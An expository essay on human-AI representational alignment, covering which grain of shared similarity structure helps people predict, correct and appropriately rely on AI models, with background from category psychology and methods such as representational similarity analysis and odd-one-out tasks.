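# Which grain of human-AI representational agreement matters for human oversight

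## Representations, grain and the three tasks of an overseer

Representational agreement is the degree to which two systems, such as a person and an AI model, treat the same things as similar and the same things as different. Psychologists study it between people, neuroscientists between brains, and machine-learning researchers between people and neural networks. Most papers call it representational alignment. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses that term for the match between the internal representations of any two information-processing systems. This matters for human oversight because a person who has to predict, correct or rely on a model uses human categories, which the model may not share. The model may also share the broad categories but not the fine ones, or the reverse.

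Alignment in this sense is separate from the alignment of values. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that shared concepts should come first, because people can hardly explain what they value in words that the system attaches to something else. One of their examples is an image model that learned to attach the word "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. Such a model still labels wolves correctly in snowy pictures.

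A representation is the internal encoding of an input. In a vision model it is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes the resulting map, in which two sheep are close together and a sheep and a cake are far apart. Researchers cannot read such a list directly from a person, so they infer human representations from brain activity or from judgements, such as which of three pictures is the odd one out. Most people pick the starfish when shown a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most of the vision models that Lampinen and Greff describe pick the cat, because their representations give more weight to background colour and texture.

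### Same answers, different similarities

A model can give the same answers as people while organising its representations in a way they would find strange. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* that ViT-B, a standard image classifier, represents lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of shared texture, colour or background. The classifier can still name a lizard correctly, because naming requires only a boundary between lizards and everything else, and such a boundary can exist whatever is represented near the lizards.

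A toy network shows how the distances between representations can change while the network's answers stay the same. Suppose its inner layer encodes each picture with two numbers, one for how animal-like the thing is and one for how leafy its texture is. A lizard gets (1, 1), a dog (1, 0) and a leaf (0, 1), so the lizard is at distance 1 from both. If we triple the texture number for every picture and have the output layer divide it by three, the answers don't change. But the lizard is now at (1, 3) and the leaf at (0, 3), so the lizard is 1 away from the leaf and 3 away from the dog. Tripling the animal number instead would put the lizard closer to the dog than to the leaf.

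Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out in full for two-layer linear networks. Such a network turns an input x into an inner representation W₁x and then into an output W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output unchanged but generally changes the similarities between the inner representations of different inputs. If H holds the inner representations of all the inputs, the table of their similarities changes from HᵀH to HᵀQᵀQH. The two tables are equal for every H only when Q just rotates or reflects the space. In one demonstration, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the items of a classification hierarchy in the shape of an elephant, with no loss of accuracy. Networks with the same internal similarities can also compute different functions.

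This freedom has limits, because the solutions to a task with the smallest weights all share a single similarity table, which the training data completely determine. Braun and colleagues show that a network must move towards such task-specific representations to withstand noise in its own weights, whereas withstanding noise in its inputs or generalising well does not require them. They proved this for linear networks and found the same principles in simulations of nonlinear ones. Agreement between two systems' representations is therefore evidence of something more than that both get the answers right, though an observer cannot infer that agreement from the answers.

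A network's internal representations can matter even when its outputs match, partly because somebody may want to change the network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search experiment with no fixed target image, and the other learned to reproduce the finished picture by conventional training. The networks' only inputs are pixel coordinates, so the researchers could display each neuron's behaviour as an image, and the two sets of images differed radically. When the researchers varied individual weights, the Picbreeder network was far better at changing one underlying concept at a time. The conventionally trained network had split single concepts into redundant pieces and mixed them with others. This is a toy domain, as the researchers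 acknowledge, and the study compares two networks rather than a network and a person. But it shows that two systems that behave identically today can respond very differently to the same kind of adjustment.

### Scale and content

Grain is how fine the distinctions are at which one assesses agreement. Coarse-grained agreement concerns how broad categories relate, for example that a lizard is closer to a dog than to a leaf. Fine-grained agreement concerns differences among similar items, such as which of two birds is more like a third. Agreement at one grain does not guarantee agreement at the other. Lampinen and Greff mention a system that can identify hundreds of makes and models of car but fails to capture what a car has in common with an airplane.

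So far, "fine" and "coarse" have described only scale, but papers often use them to describe content as well. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) explains fine-grained similarity as similarity within a category (how alike two butterfly species are) and coarse-grained similarity as broad structure (how alike a buffalo and a spider are, relative to grass). It also describes the fine kind as "lower-level visual similarity" and the coarse kind as semantic. Its datasets for fine agreement include NIGHTS, which records judgements of how alike images look, and the Levels dataset (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues), which records judgements of subtle differences in meaning within a category. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, and both results would be called fine-grained alignment.

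Content therefore needs its own axis, which separates perceptual properties such as colour, texture and layout from conceptual properties such as being food or being alive. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, show how far two systems can differ in content while doing the same task. They took 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices over pictures of 1,854 objects, simulated 20 million such choices from the image classifier VGG-16, and extracted the dimensions that best accounted for each set. Human choices depended mostly on semantic dimensions, such as relation to food or technology, while the network's depended more often on visual ones (round, green, stringy) or on mixtures. Language models seem to err in the opposite direction. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations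 from language prediction* (2025), similarities from a language model failed to predict human choices most often when people had chosen by colour, followed by texture and shape.

The two kinds of content are also only weakly related in the objects themselves. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) compared 4,950 pairs of concepts by their visual distance in an image model and their distance in WordNet, a hand-built taxonomy of word meanings. The correlation was 0.155, so each measure accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in the other. Combining the two scales with the two kinds of content gives four kinds of agreement.

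| | Perceptual content | Conceptual content |
|---|---|---|
| **Between categories (coarse)** | A lizard goes with a leaf, because both are green and mottled | A lizard goes with a dog, because both are animals |
| **Within a category (fine)** | Of two butterfly photographs, one is closer to a third in wing pattern and layout | A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is |

The robin and the penguin illustrate typicality, meaning how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. Typicality is fine-grained because it concerns differences within one category, but its content is conceptual. It can be tested without pictures, although much fine-grained work uses them. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for it by measuring how close the encoding of the word "robin" lies to that of the word "bird" and comparing the result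 with human ratings. The boundary between the perceptual and conceptual columns is soft. People's reasons for calling a robin typical include its size and song, which they can see and hear, and the raters in Mahner and colleagues' study needed a mixed label for dimensions such as "green and organic".

An experiment shows why the top left cell is worth including, even though few people sort the world that way. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks to sort photographs into between 2 and 64 broad classes. When they derived the classes from the main axes of variation in another network's learned features, as few as eight classes were enough to match or exceed a 1,000-class network in similarity to activity in human and macaque visual cortex. When they based the classes on raw pixel statistics,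 such as luminance and contrast, the networks scored below an untrained network. Both sets of classes were equally coarse, so the difference must come from their content.

### Predicting, correcting and trusting

Three of an overseer's tasks depend on how the person's categories relate to the model's. Predicting means saying what the model will do on a new case. Correcting means changing the model or its output after an error, preferably so that the error does not recur on similar cases. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

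Colin and colleagues name clinical decision support among the high-stakes settings where vision models are coming into use. A dermatologist, for example, might use software that labels photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless mole. To predict the output for a burn, which has no label, the dermatologist needs to know which broad group the model's representation puts burns nearest to. This is a question of coarse agreement. If the next patient has two moles, one slightly more irregular than the other, the prediction depends on whether the model and the dermatologist rank small irregularities alike, and knowing that the model separates moles from burns as a doctor would doesn't help.

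Suppose next that the software calls a harmless mole a melanoma, and the dermatologist sends the photograph back with the right label. Further training on that photograph will tend to shift the model's answers on nearby photographs in its representation. If those show similar moles, the correction spreads where it should. If the model has grouped photographs by whether a ruler lies beside the lesion, the same correction may lead it to label melanomas with rulers as harmless, and the doctor will have no reason to expect this. The doctor and the model therefore need to agree about near neighbours, and which features make photographs neighbours matters at least as much as the scale of the agreement. A correction with a wider reach needs coarse agreement as well. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues give the example of a single lizard picture used to represent all animals, which is a poor teaching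 example for a model that places lizards among the fruit. Corrections in words face a related difficulty, at least between people. In research reviewed by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, mismatched word meanings predict failures of communication.

Trust is the difficult case because more agreement could make it worse. A model that has trouble distinguishing the same pairs of lesions as a dermatologist will tend to be wrong when the dermatologist is wrong, so its confirmation of a diagnosis will be weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct. A model that draws different fine distinctions might catch what the doctor misses, but it might also make errors that the doctor finds baffling. A feeling of understanding is not a safe guide either. Colin and colleagues asked people to describe and locate the features that vision models respond to, and participants were most confident about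 DINOv2, the model whose features they located least accurately.

Because the clinic example is invented, reasoning from it yields hypotheses about grain rather than findings. It still gives reason to doubt that one grain will serve all three tasks equally well.

### The competing answers

The main evidence for the view that coarse agreement matters most comes from Colin and colleagues. Across six vision models, they found that people understood a model's features better when its broad categories matched human ones, while agreement on fine similarities made no detectable difference. Shared broad categories may help because they let a person tell what sort of thing a feature is about. However, six models is a small sample, and people who understand a feature may still be unable to predict, correct or rely on the system that contains it.

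The case for fine agreement starts with language models. Shani and colleagues found that more than 40 of them recover human category boundaries well above chance, but their encodings track human typicality only weakly. If models already share our broad categories, the remaining surprises should come from within them, and in a clinic the serious confusions are usually between things that look alike. But Shani and colleagues did not measure any overseer's performance either. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in vision models, whose broad relations are less reliable than their fine ones. The grain that is lacking may therefore depend on the type of model.

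Others would say that the grain has to match the task. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) notes, citing older work in philosophy and psychology, that similarity has no single definition. Amos Tversky showed in 1977 that people's similarity judgements shift with context and are not symmetric. Robert Nosofsky found in 1986 that a geometric map can fit these judgements very well once its dimensions are reweighted for the context. An overseer's task is one such context. This answer fits the dermatologist's day best, but it is also the hardest to refute, because almost any pattern of results can be called a match after the fact. To make it testable, its proponents have to specify in advance which grain a given task needs.

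The remaining answer is error overlap, the extent to which a person and a model are wrong on the same cases, which concerns behaviour rather than representations. One reason to consider it, given in the survey by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, is that closer representational agreement does not always bring more similar behaviour. Errors need to be compared directly, because two systems can be equally accurate and still fail on different cases. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) followed pairs of networks with different training histories through the same final phase of training. They ended at 98.6 and 98.5 percent accuracy on average, but their internal representations still differed, and they gave different answers on 2.74 percent of cases. The two error rates add up to about 2.9 percent. If all these figures refer to the same test cases, the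 networks were hardly ever wrong together, and someone who knew where one failed would have learned almost nothing about where to check the other.

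## What the psychology of categories predicts

An overseer predicting how a model will treat a new case usually judges which cases they have already seen it resembles. Psychologists have studied how people make such judgments about ordinary objects since the 1970s. They have found which level of category people use first, how expertise changes that level, and how far people generalize from one thing to another. These findings make it possible to predict the grain of agreement a particular overseer will need.

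### The basic level

A person can describe the same object as furniture, a chair or a kitchen chair. Psychologists call these the superordinate, basic and subordinate levels. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that the basic level is the most inclusive one at which the members of a category still have many attributes in common. They asked 200 students to list the attributes of objects named at one of the three levels. Twenty students saw each name, and the researchers kept the attributes that at least six of them listed. After seven judges corrected the lists, "furniture" had no common attributes. Table, lamp and chair had an average of 7.0, and subtypes such as kitchen chair and floor lamp had only 7.8. The pattern was the same when students described how they move when they use the objects. Furniture had 1 shared movement, compared with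 11.7 at the basic level and 12.3 at the subordinate level.

The researchers explained this with cue validity, which is how well an attribute predicts a category. It rises with how often the attribute occurs in that category and falls with how often it occurs in others. A category's total cue validity is the sum of the cue validities of the attributes its members share. Suppose all chairs share four attributes that nothing else has, and half of all chairs are kitchen chairs. Each attribute predicts "chair" with probability 1, for a total of 4. Each predicts "kitchen chair" with probability 0.5, for a total of 2, plus the cue validity of any attributes specific to kitchen chairs. Furniture has a total close to zero because its members have so few attributes in common.

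Rosch and colleagues had expected the basic level for living things to be categories such as maple, trout and sparrow, based on anthropologists' work on plant names. But for their students the basic level was "bird". The students already had 14 common attributes for "bird", and only slightly more for narrower categories, with 16.0 for cardinal, eagle and sparrow and 16.5 for finer types such as song sparrow.

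The levels differ in content as well as scale. Students listed few attributes for superordinates such as tool and vehicle, and most of those were general functions. The attributes they added at the subordinate level were almost all adjectives. People's broad categories therefore depend a good deal on what things are for, and their narrow ones on qualities like size and colour. So scale and content are partly linked in people, even though they can be defined separately.

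### What expertise changes

Rosch and colleagues wondered whether a fish specialist would have listed enough features for trout and bass to move the basic level down to those categories. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested this with 12 dog experts and 12 birdwatchers, each with at least ten years' experience. Each person was an expert on one kind of animal and a novice on the other, which avoids many of the usual differences between expert and novice groups. In their own domain, people listed almost as many new features for "robin" or "beagle" as for "bird" or "dog". When asked to name pictures quickly, they used the specific name on 57 percent of trials in their own domain and 21 percent in the other.

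Reaction times showed the same change. Birdwatchers took 635 milliseconds to confirm that a picture showed a particular kind of bird, such as a robin, and 616 to confirm that it showed a bird. For pictures of dogs, they took 731 milliseconds to confirm the breed and 638 to confirm that the animal was a dog. Experts reach the level below "bird" more easily, but "bird" remains the most general category whose members have similar shapes, so Tanaka and Taylor did not conclude that experts acquire a second basic level.

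This effect varies with the kind of expertise. Birdwatchers gave the specific name on 74 percent of bird pictures, but dog experts on only 40 percent of dog pictures. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that birdwatching consists largely of telling species apart, whereas dog experts mostly train, groom and breed one or two breeds. They also mention a contrary result from Murphy and Wright (1984), who found that expert clinical psychologists had less distinctive categories than novices. That result deserves some weight here because much of what overseers judge, such as whether an answer is evasive, is more like a clinical category than a bird species.

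Ordinary people's expertise also varies by domain. Tanaka and Taylor point out that a collie owner may know collies well but know little about other breeds. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, asked 365 Italian speakers to name types of 187 everyday things. The number of types that at least a tenth of participants named ranged from 1, for things like sunflowers, to 31, for pasta and dogs. Culture also affects how specifically people name things. Tanaka and Taylor cite fieldwork among the Tzeltal Maya, who usually identify a plant at the level of "oak" where an American student would say "tree". Because a person can be a novice in one domain and not in another, a study of oversight would have to measure expertise in the relevant domain rather than assume it from job titles.

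### Typical members and uncertain edges

Rosch and Mervis proposed that people find an item more typical of a category the more attributes it shares with other members and the fewer it shares with members of neighbouring categories. In McCloskey and Glucksberg's *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students decided in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. On items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers between sessions. A disagreement between a model and an overseer about bookends is therefore only weak evidence that their categories differ.

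Some atypical members of a category are easy to identify, however. Murphy and Brownell found in 1985 that people are faster to confirm that a picture shows a penguin than that it shows a bird. Penguins look so unlike other birds that even novices identify them at the finer level, as penguins rather than as birds.

Typicality also affects what people infer. Osherson and colleagues studied this in 1990 under the name category-based induction, using properties about which people know nothing, so that only the categories could guide them. If robins have some unfamiliar enzyme, do all birds have it? People find that argument stronger than the same argument from penguins. Osherson and colleagues' model scores an argument as

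strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage,

where similarity is how close the known cases are to the category in the conclusion, coverage is how well they represent the smallest category that includes everything mentioned, and α is the weight a person gives to similarity. The model also accounts for a fallacy. People tend to find the step from robins to all birds more convincing than the step from robins to ostriches, although ostriches are birds. Coverage is the same in both arguments, but robins resemble birds in general more than they resemble ostriches. Induction on this account uses two grains at once, because similarity can concern close neighbours while coverage requires a broader category to generalise over. The patterns are robust among American college students, though some of them do not carry over well to other populations.

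Someone who reasons this way will start to doubt how a model handles birds in general after seeing it mislabel a robin, but will see the same mistake on a penguin as a quirk. Whether that reaction is right depends on which birds are central for the model, and Shani and colleagues found only a weak match between human typicality and what is central in language models.

### Shepard's law

Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that the tendency to extend a property from one thing to another falls off roughly as exp(−d), where d is the psychological distance between them. Researchers obtain these distances by multidimensional scaling, which uses people's similarity ratings, or how often they confuse items, to make a map on which similar items are close together.

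Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, summarise the reasoning behind the law. Suppose a person eats an unfamiliar berry and falls ill. Other berries of the same kind will presumably have the same effect, but the person doesn't know how wide the kind is. Shepard treats the kind as a region of the map, of unknown size and position, that contains the first berry. On a map with one dimension the region is an interval of some length s. The chance that a randomly placed interval covers the first berry is proportional to s, and the chance that it also covers a second berry at distance d is proportional to s − d, or zero if the interval is shorter than d. If p(s) is the probability of each length, the chance that the second berry is harmful too is

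g(d) = ∫ₐ (s − d) p(s) ds ÷ ∫₀ s p(s) ds, with a = d and both integrals running to infinity.

If we know only that kinds have an average width m, the assumption that adds the least information is p(s) = (1/m) exp(−s/m). This gives exactly g(d) = exp(−d/m), or exp(−d) if we measure distance in units of m. Shepard found that other reasonable assumptions about size give nearly the same curve.

Most of the early evidence came from simple stimuli such as colours and geometric shapes. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) tested the law on 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. The researchers told 2,406 people that the animal in one picture had an enzyme with an invented name, and asked how likely it was that the animal in another picture had it too. An exponential curve fitted the 390,819 ratings better than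 a straight line, and a far more flexible curve fitted barely better than the exponential. But the fitted curves levelled off above zero, at 0.15 for animals and 0.38 for vegetables, where 1 means full generalisation. Some of that floor probably comes from how the researchers standardised the ratings. Plain exp(−d) is still a simplification, and it may understate how much people generalise between distant items.

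The law can be used to estimate how wrong an overseer's predictions would be if the overseer's space differed from the model's. Suppose an overseer sees a model fail on one photograph and wants to predict whether it will fail on a second. The two photographs are 0.5 apart in the overseer's space, so the overseer expects the failure to carry over with probability exp(−0.5), or 0.61. They are 3 apart in the model's space, so the actual probability is exp(−3), or 0.05. Over a hundred such pairs, the overseer would expect about 61 recurrences and see about 5. With the distances swapped, the overseer would expect about 5 and see about 61. This second mistake is more dangerous because the overseer has little reason to check those cases.

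Two faults can produce these numbers. The model may have arranged the photographs differently, for example by their backgrounds. Or it may have the same arrangement as the person but narrower kinds. If the person expects kinds to be 2 units wide on average and the model's are a third of a unit wide, two photographs 1 unit apart give 0.61 for the person and 0.05 for the model. Relative to the width of the kinds, every distance is then six times as large for the model as for the person, so the two sets of distances would correlate perfectly even though the person would be badly wrong about how far the failure spreads.

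The shape of the curve also affects which disagreements matter most. Moving a pair from 0.5 apart to 1 lowers the carry-over from 0.61 to 0.37, while moving it from 3 to 3.5 lowers it only from 0.05 to 0.03. A person and a model therefore need to agree mainly on pairs that at least one of them places close together, such as two similar sparrows, or a lizard and a fruit if the model happens to put them side by side. Disagreement about exactly how far a sparrow is from a truck has little effect, provided both put it far away. Shepard's law thus implies that both fine disagreements and the worst coarse ones matter, while the rest make little difference.

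All this assumes that a model's errors spread through its representational space as a property does in Shepard's theory. Shepard meant the law to hold for any intelligent being, but a network's answers also depend on the layers that read its representations. Overseers also usually see many cases, while the original law covers only generalization from one known case to one new one, as *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* notes. Shepard and Kannappan simulated learning from more than one case with a small network and 20 stimuli arranged along a line. After the network learned that one stimulus had some consequence, its predictions of that consequence fell off exponentially on either side. When a neighbouring stimulus turned out not to have the consequence, the predictions dropped sharply at the boundary between the two. Like people, the network learned quickly when the stimuli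 with the consequence were all next to each other, and more slowly when they were scattered among the rest.

### Similar in what respect?

Shepard's law gives each pair of items one distance, which is the same in both directions whatever the question. Tversky found that people's similarity judgments can be asymmetric. For example, people say that Nepal is more similar to China than China is to Nepal, which a single distance cannot reproduce. He proposed that people compare features and give more weight to the distinctive features of the thing they are asking about than to those of the thing they compare it with. Suppose the two countries share 3 features, Nepal has 1 of its own, and China, which most people know more about, has 5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, Nepal's similarity to China is 3 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.2, and China's similarity to Nepal is 3 − 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = −1.2. An overseer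 might likewise expect a failure on a familiar case to carry over to an obscure one more readily than the reverse. Marjieh and colleagues could not have seen such an effect in their curves, because they combined the ratings for the two directions into one score before fitting.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a more radical objection in 1972. He argued that any two things are similar in some respect, so calling them similar is uninformative until we specify the respect, and once we do, the word "similar" adds nothing. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, accept that similarity is useful only if one can specify the respects. They reject restricting it to hard-wired perception as too narrow, and argue that the process of comparing two things helps determine which respects count. *The role of similarity in categorization* also defends similarity, arguing that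 it can be constrained enough to at least partly explain many categories.

This defence saves similarity as a concept, but not the idea of one correct grain. Whether two mushrooms are alike depends on whether someone wants to paint them or eat them, and only the eater needs to distinguish look-alike species. For an overseer, the relevant respect is whatever the model's errors depend on, and the overseer often doesn't know what that is. A general similarity rating won't necessarily capture it. Marjieh and colleagues compared general ratings with the enzyme ratings for the same photographs and found correlations of 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. Much of the decline is noise, since the correlation between random halves of the enzyme ratings also fell, from 0.58 for animals to 0.19 for vegetables. Even for animals, though, judging two things similar was not quite the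 same as expecting them to share a hidden property.

I would not conclude from this that grain is a useless idea.

 The objection does mean that any prediction about it has to name the task and the person as well.

### Predictions about overseers

The predictions below are inferences from research on how people reason about animals, furniture and fruit. None of those studies measured how people predict, correct or rely on an AI model.

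Novices' ability to predict a model's failures should depend mainly on how well the model agrees with people at the basic level and above. If two models match people equally well on differences within categories, but only one relates the categories to each other as people do, novices should predict that model's failures better. If the models differ only in how well they match people below the basic level, novices should do about equally well with both, except on items like penguins that stand out from their category. A clear benefit to novices from agreement about ordinary sparrows would count against this prediction. Fine distinctions inside a model can still hurt a novice. A person who sees all sparrows as much the same will expect a failure on one to recur on the others, and will be wrong if the model separates them. Making the model's distinctions more like a birdwatcher's would not help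 someone who doesn't draw those distinctions.

Experts should need agreement below the basic level as well, since they keep the broad categories and add finer ones. They should benefit from this finer agreement only in their own domain, which Tanaka and Taylor's design could test. Birdwatchers should gain from a model's fine agreement about birds but not about dogs, and dog experts should show the reverse, though probably with a smaller gain. The benefit may also shrink under time pressure. Jolicoeur and colleagues found in 1984 that a limited view of a picture impaired subordinate-level categorisation more than basic-level categorisation, so a hurried expert may behave more like a novice.

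The psychology of categories predicts that overseers will be most confident about a model's behaviour on items they find typical and less confident on borderline ones, whether or not the model is any less accurate there. It also predicts that they will draw broader conclusions from a failure on a typical item than from one on an atypical item. Where the model's errors don't follow human typicality, this confidence will be misplaced. A test could detect this by asking people to predict the model's behaviour on each item and rate their confidence.

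Shepard and Kannappan's simulation also suggests that if a model's failures are close together in the overseer's space, the overseer should need only a few examples to anticipate the rest. If the same number of failures is scattered across that space, learning should be much slower, even when a single feature, such as a ruler in the photograph, explains them all. Telling the overseer about the ruler should then remove most of the difference, because the overseer would know what the failures have in common.

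## How agreement is measured at each grain

Testing these predictions requires a separate score for each grain of agreement. Researchers usually compare people and models using either representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two full tables of dissimilarities, or the odd-one-out task, which compares single choices among three items. Either method can give a high overall score to a model that disagrees with people about every fine distinction.

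### Representational similarity analysis

The units of a neural network have no known counterparts in a person's brain, so researchers can't compare the two systems unit by unit. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed comparing dissimilarities instead. Each dissimilarity relates two items within one system, so it doesn't matter how many units the other system has or what they do.

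The procedure that Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe in *Representational geometry* (2013) starts with a set of items that both systems encounter, such as the same photographs. For each system, the researcher builds a table of how differently it represents every pair of items. A common measure for models is

d(i, j) = 1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the lists of numbers that represent items i and j, and r is the Pearson correlation between the lists. For people, the dissimilarities can come from ratings, from how often they confuse two items, or from how far apart they place pictures on a screen. A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The researcher then correlates the two tables across those pairs:

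agreement = Σ(p − p̄)(m − m̄) ÷ √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²),

where p is the person's dissimilarity for a pair, m is the model's, and p̄ and m̄ are the averages over all pairs. The score runs from −1 for exactly opposite patterns to 1 for a perfect match.

Suppose the items are three animals and three tools, which make 15 pairs.

| Pair | Person's dissimilarity | Model's dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
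| Dog and cat | 1 | 3 |
| Dog and horse | 2 | 2 |
| Cat and horse | 3 | 1 |
| Hammer and mallet | 1 | 3 |
| Hammer and saw | 2 | 2 |
| Mallet and saw | 3 | 1 |
| Each of the nine pairs of an animal and a tool | 8 | 8 |

The 15 dissimilarities average 5.6 for both the person and the model, so values of 1, 2, 3 and 8 differ from the average by −4.6, −3.6, −2.6 and 2.4. The three animal pairs contribute (−4.6)(−2.6) + (−3.6)(−3.6) + (−2.6)(−4.6) = 36.88 to the numerator, and the three tool pairs contribute the same. The nine mixed pairs contribute 9 × 2.4² = 51.84, for a total of 125.6. The squared deviations add up to 133.6 for each system, so the agreement is 125.6 ÷ 133.6 = 0.94. This overall score barely reflects the disagreement within categories, where the correlation across the six pairs is −1. For example, the dog and the cat are the most alike of the animal pairs for the person but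 the least alike for the model.

The score is so high because 97 percent of the variation in each column comes from the gap between the two categories, and only 3 percent from differences within them. Perfect agreement on the larger part and perfect disagreement on the smaller part give 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. A model that treated all animals as identical and all tools as identical would score higher, at 0.98. The effect weakens as the categories move closer together. If the mixed pairs had a dissimilarity of 4, the same reversal within categories would reduce the overall score to 0.57.

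Many researchers correlate the ranks of the dissimilarities to avoid assuming that the two systems' scales are linearly related. In the example, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.85, which still looks like good agreement. Spearman's correlation can also favour the wrong model. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014), Nili, Wingfield and colleagues simulated the brain activity of 12 people viewing 92 images, with broad clusters and finer structure inside them, so they knew which model was correct. By Spearman's correlation, the true model did significantly worse than two categorical models, which treat many pairs of images as equally dissimilar. The categorical models predict no order among these tied pairs, so noise in the measurements cannot contradict them there.

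Nili and colleagues recommend a different rank correlation, Kendall's τ_A, when some of the models predict ties. τ_A is the number of pairs of dissimilarities that both systems order the same way, minus the number they order in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. In the six-item example, a model that distinguishes only the two categories scores 0.96 by Spearman's correlation, compared with 1 for a perfect match. By τ_A it scores 0.51, compared with 0.63 for a perfect match, which can't reach 1 because the person's table contains ties. Neural networks seldom produce exact ties, so Spearman's correlation is usually safe for comparing one network with another, though it still combines the two grains in one number.

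Scoring each grain separately solves that problem. For fine agreement, a researcher can correlate the two systems' dissimilarities for pairs of items within each category, then average the correlations. For coarse agreement, the researcher can average the dissimilarities between each pair of categories, then correlate those averages across the two systems. This requires at least three categories, because two give only one average per system, which leaves nothing to correlate. Adding plants to animals and tools, for example, lets the researcher test whether both systems put animals closer to plants than to tools. Kriegeskorte and Kievit also illustrate why one cannot infer fine structure from coarse structure. In their sketches, the same two categories separate cleanly whether the items inside them are all distinct, distinct in only one category, or impossible to tell apart.

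### The odd-one-out task

*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) explains that researchers often prefer relative comparisons because people find it hard to give consistent similarity ratings. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the others, which implies that the remaining two are the most similar pair. The choice doesn't depend on whether the person tends to give high or low ratings.

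Researchers use a vision model's representations to work out which item in a triplet it would choose as the odd one out. They calculate the similarity of each pair of items, often as the dot product of their representations, and the item outside the most similar pair is the model's choice. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model and the person choose the same item. Random guessing gives an accuracy of one third.

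A model's similarities also determine how close each choice was. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, give the probability that item a is the odd one out as

P(a) = w(b,c) ÷ [w(b,c) + w(a,b) + w(a,c)],

where w(i,j) = exp(S(i,j)/T) is the weight of a pair and T, the temperature, controls how strongly the choices follow the similarities. Suppose a robin and a sparrow have a similarity of 2 in a model, and each has a similarity of 0 to a truck. The truck is then the odd one out with probability 0.79 when T is 1, 0.96 when T is 0.5 and 0.58 when T is 2. For three sparrows with similarities of 2, 1.9 and 1.8, the probabilities when T is 1 are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, which is barely better than guessing.

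The third item sets the grain of the question. Showing a robin and a sparrow with a truck tests whether the model separates birds from vehicles, while replacing the truck with a wren tests whether it distinguishes among small birds. Mahner and colleagues define the similarity of two images as the probability that people keep them together across many third items, so their measure averages over these contexts. If researchers draw the third items at random from all kinds of objects, most will have little in common with either bird.

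The three animals and three tools form 20 triplets, 18 of which mix the two categories. The person and the model choose the same odd one out in all 18, because for both, any two animals or any two tools are closer than an animal and a tool. They disagree on the other two triplets, one made up of the three animals and the other of the three tools. Accuracy is therefore 90 percent overall but zero on those two triplets, which are the only ones that test fine-grained agreement.

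### Noise ceilings

People also disagree with each other, so no model can match all of them. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model can be expected to reach given this disagreement. In RSA, Nili and colleagues estimate it as a range. For the upper end, they correlate each person's table with the average of everyone's tables, which gives a slightly high estimate because the average includes that person. For the lower end, they correlate each person's table with the average of everyone else's.

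For the odd-one-out task, Avitan and Golan used the answers of 30 people who had all judged the same 1,000 triplets. They compared each person's answer with the most common answer among the other 29, and the two matched 67.8 percent of the time. A model with 60 percent accuracy is therefore only about 8 percentage points below the best possible score.

Much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports that people who saw the same triplet twice gave the same answer 86 percent of the time. That figure is probably too high, because only 16 to 20 other triplets separated the repetitions and people may have remembered their answers. Still, an overseer is usually one person, and a model that reaches the ceiling for people in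 general could disagree with that person's stable judgments.

Some models score above a noise ceiling, which can happen when researchers compare them with the majority answer. Suppose that on every triplet seven people in ten choose the same picture. An individual will match the majority about 70 percent of the time, but a model that always chooses the most popular picture will match it every time. If researchers instead compare the model with one person's answer to each triplet, as they do on most THINGS triplets, its expected score cannot exceed 70 percent.

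### What THINGS, Levels and NIGHTS ask of people

Most image comparisons in this field use one of three datasets. The largest, THINGS, has photographs of 1,854 objects, which Hebart and colleagues selected to represent the nameable objects of American English. They also collected the 4.7 million human choices that Mahner and colleagues analysed, which came from 12,340 people. These choices cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets of objects.

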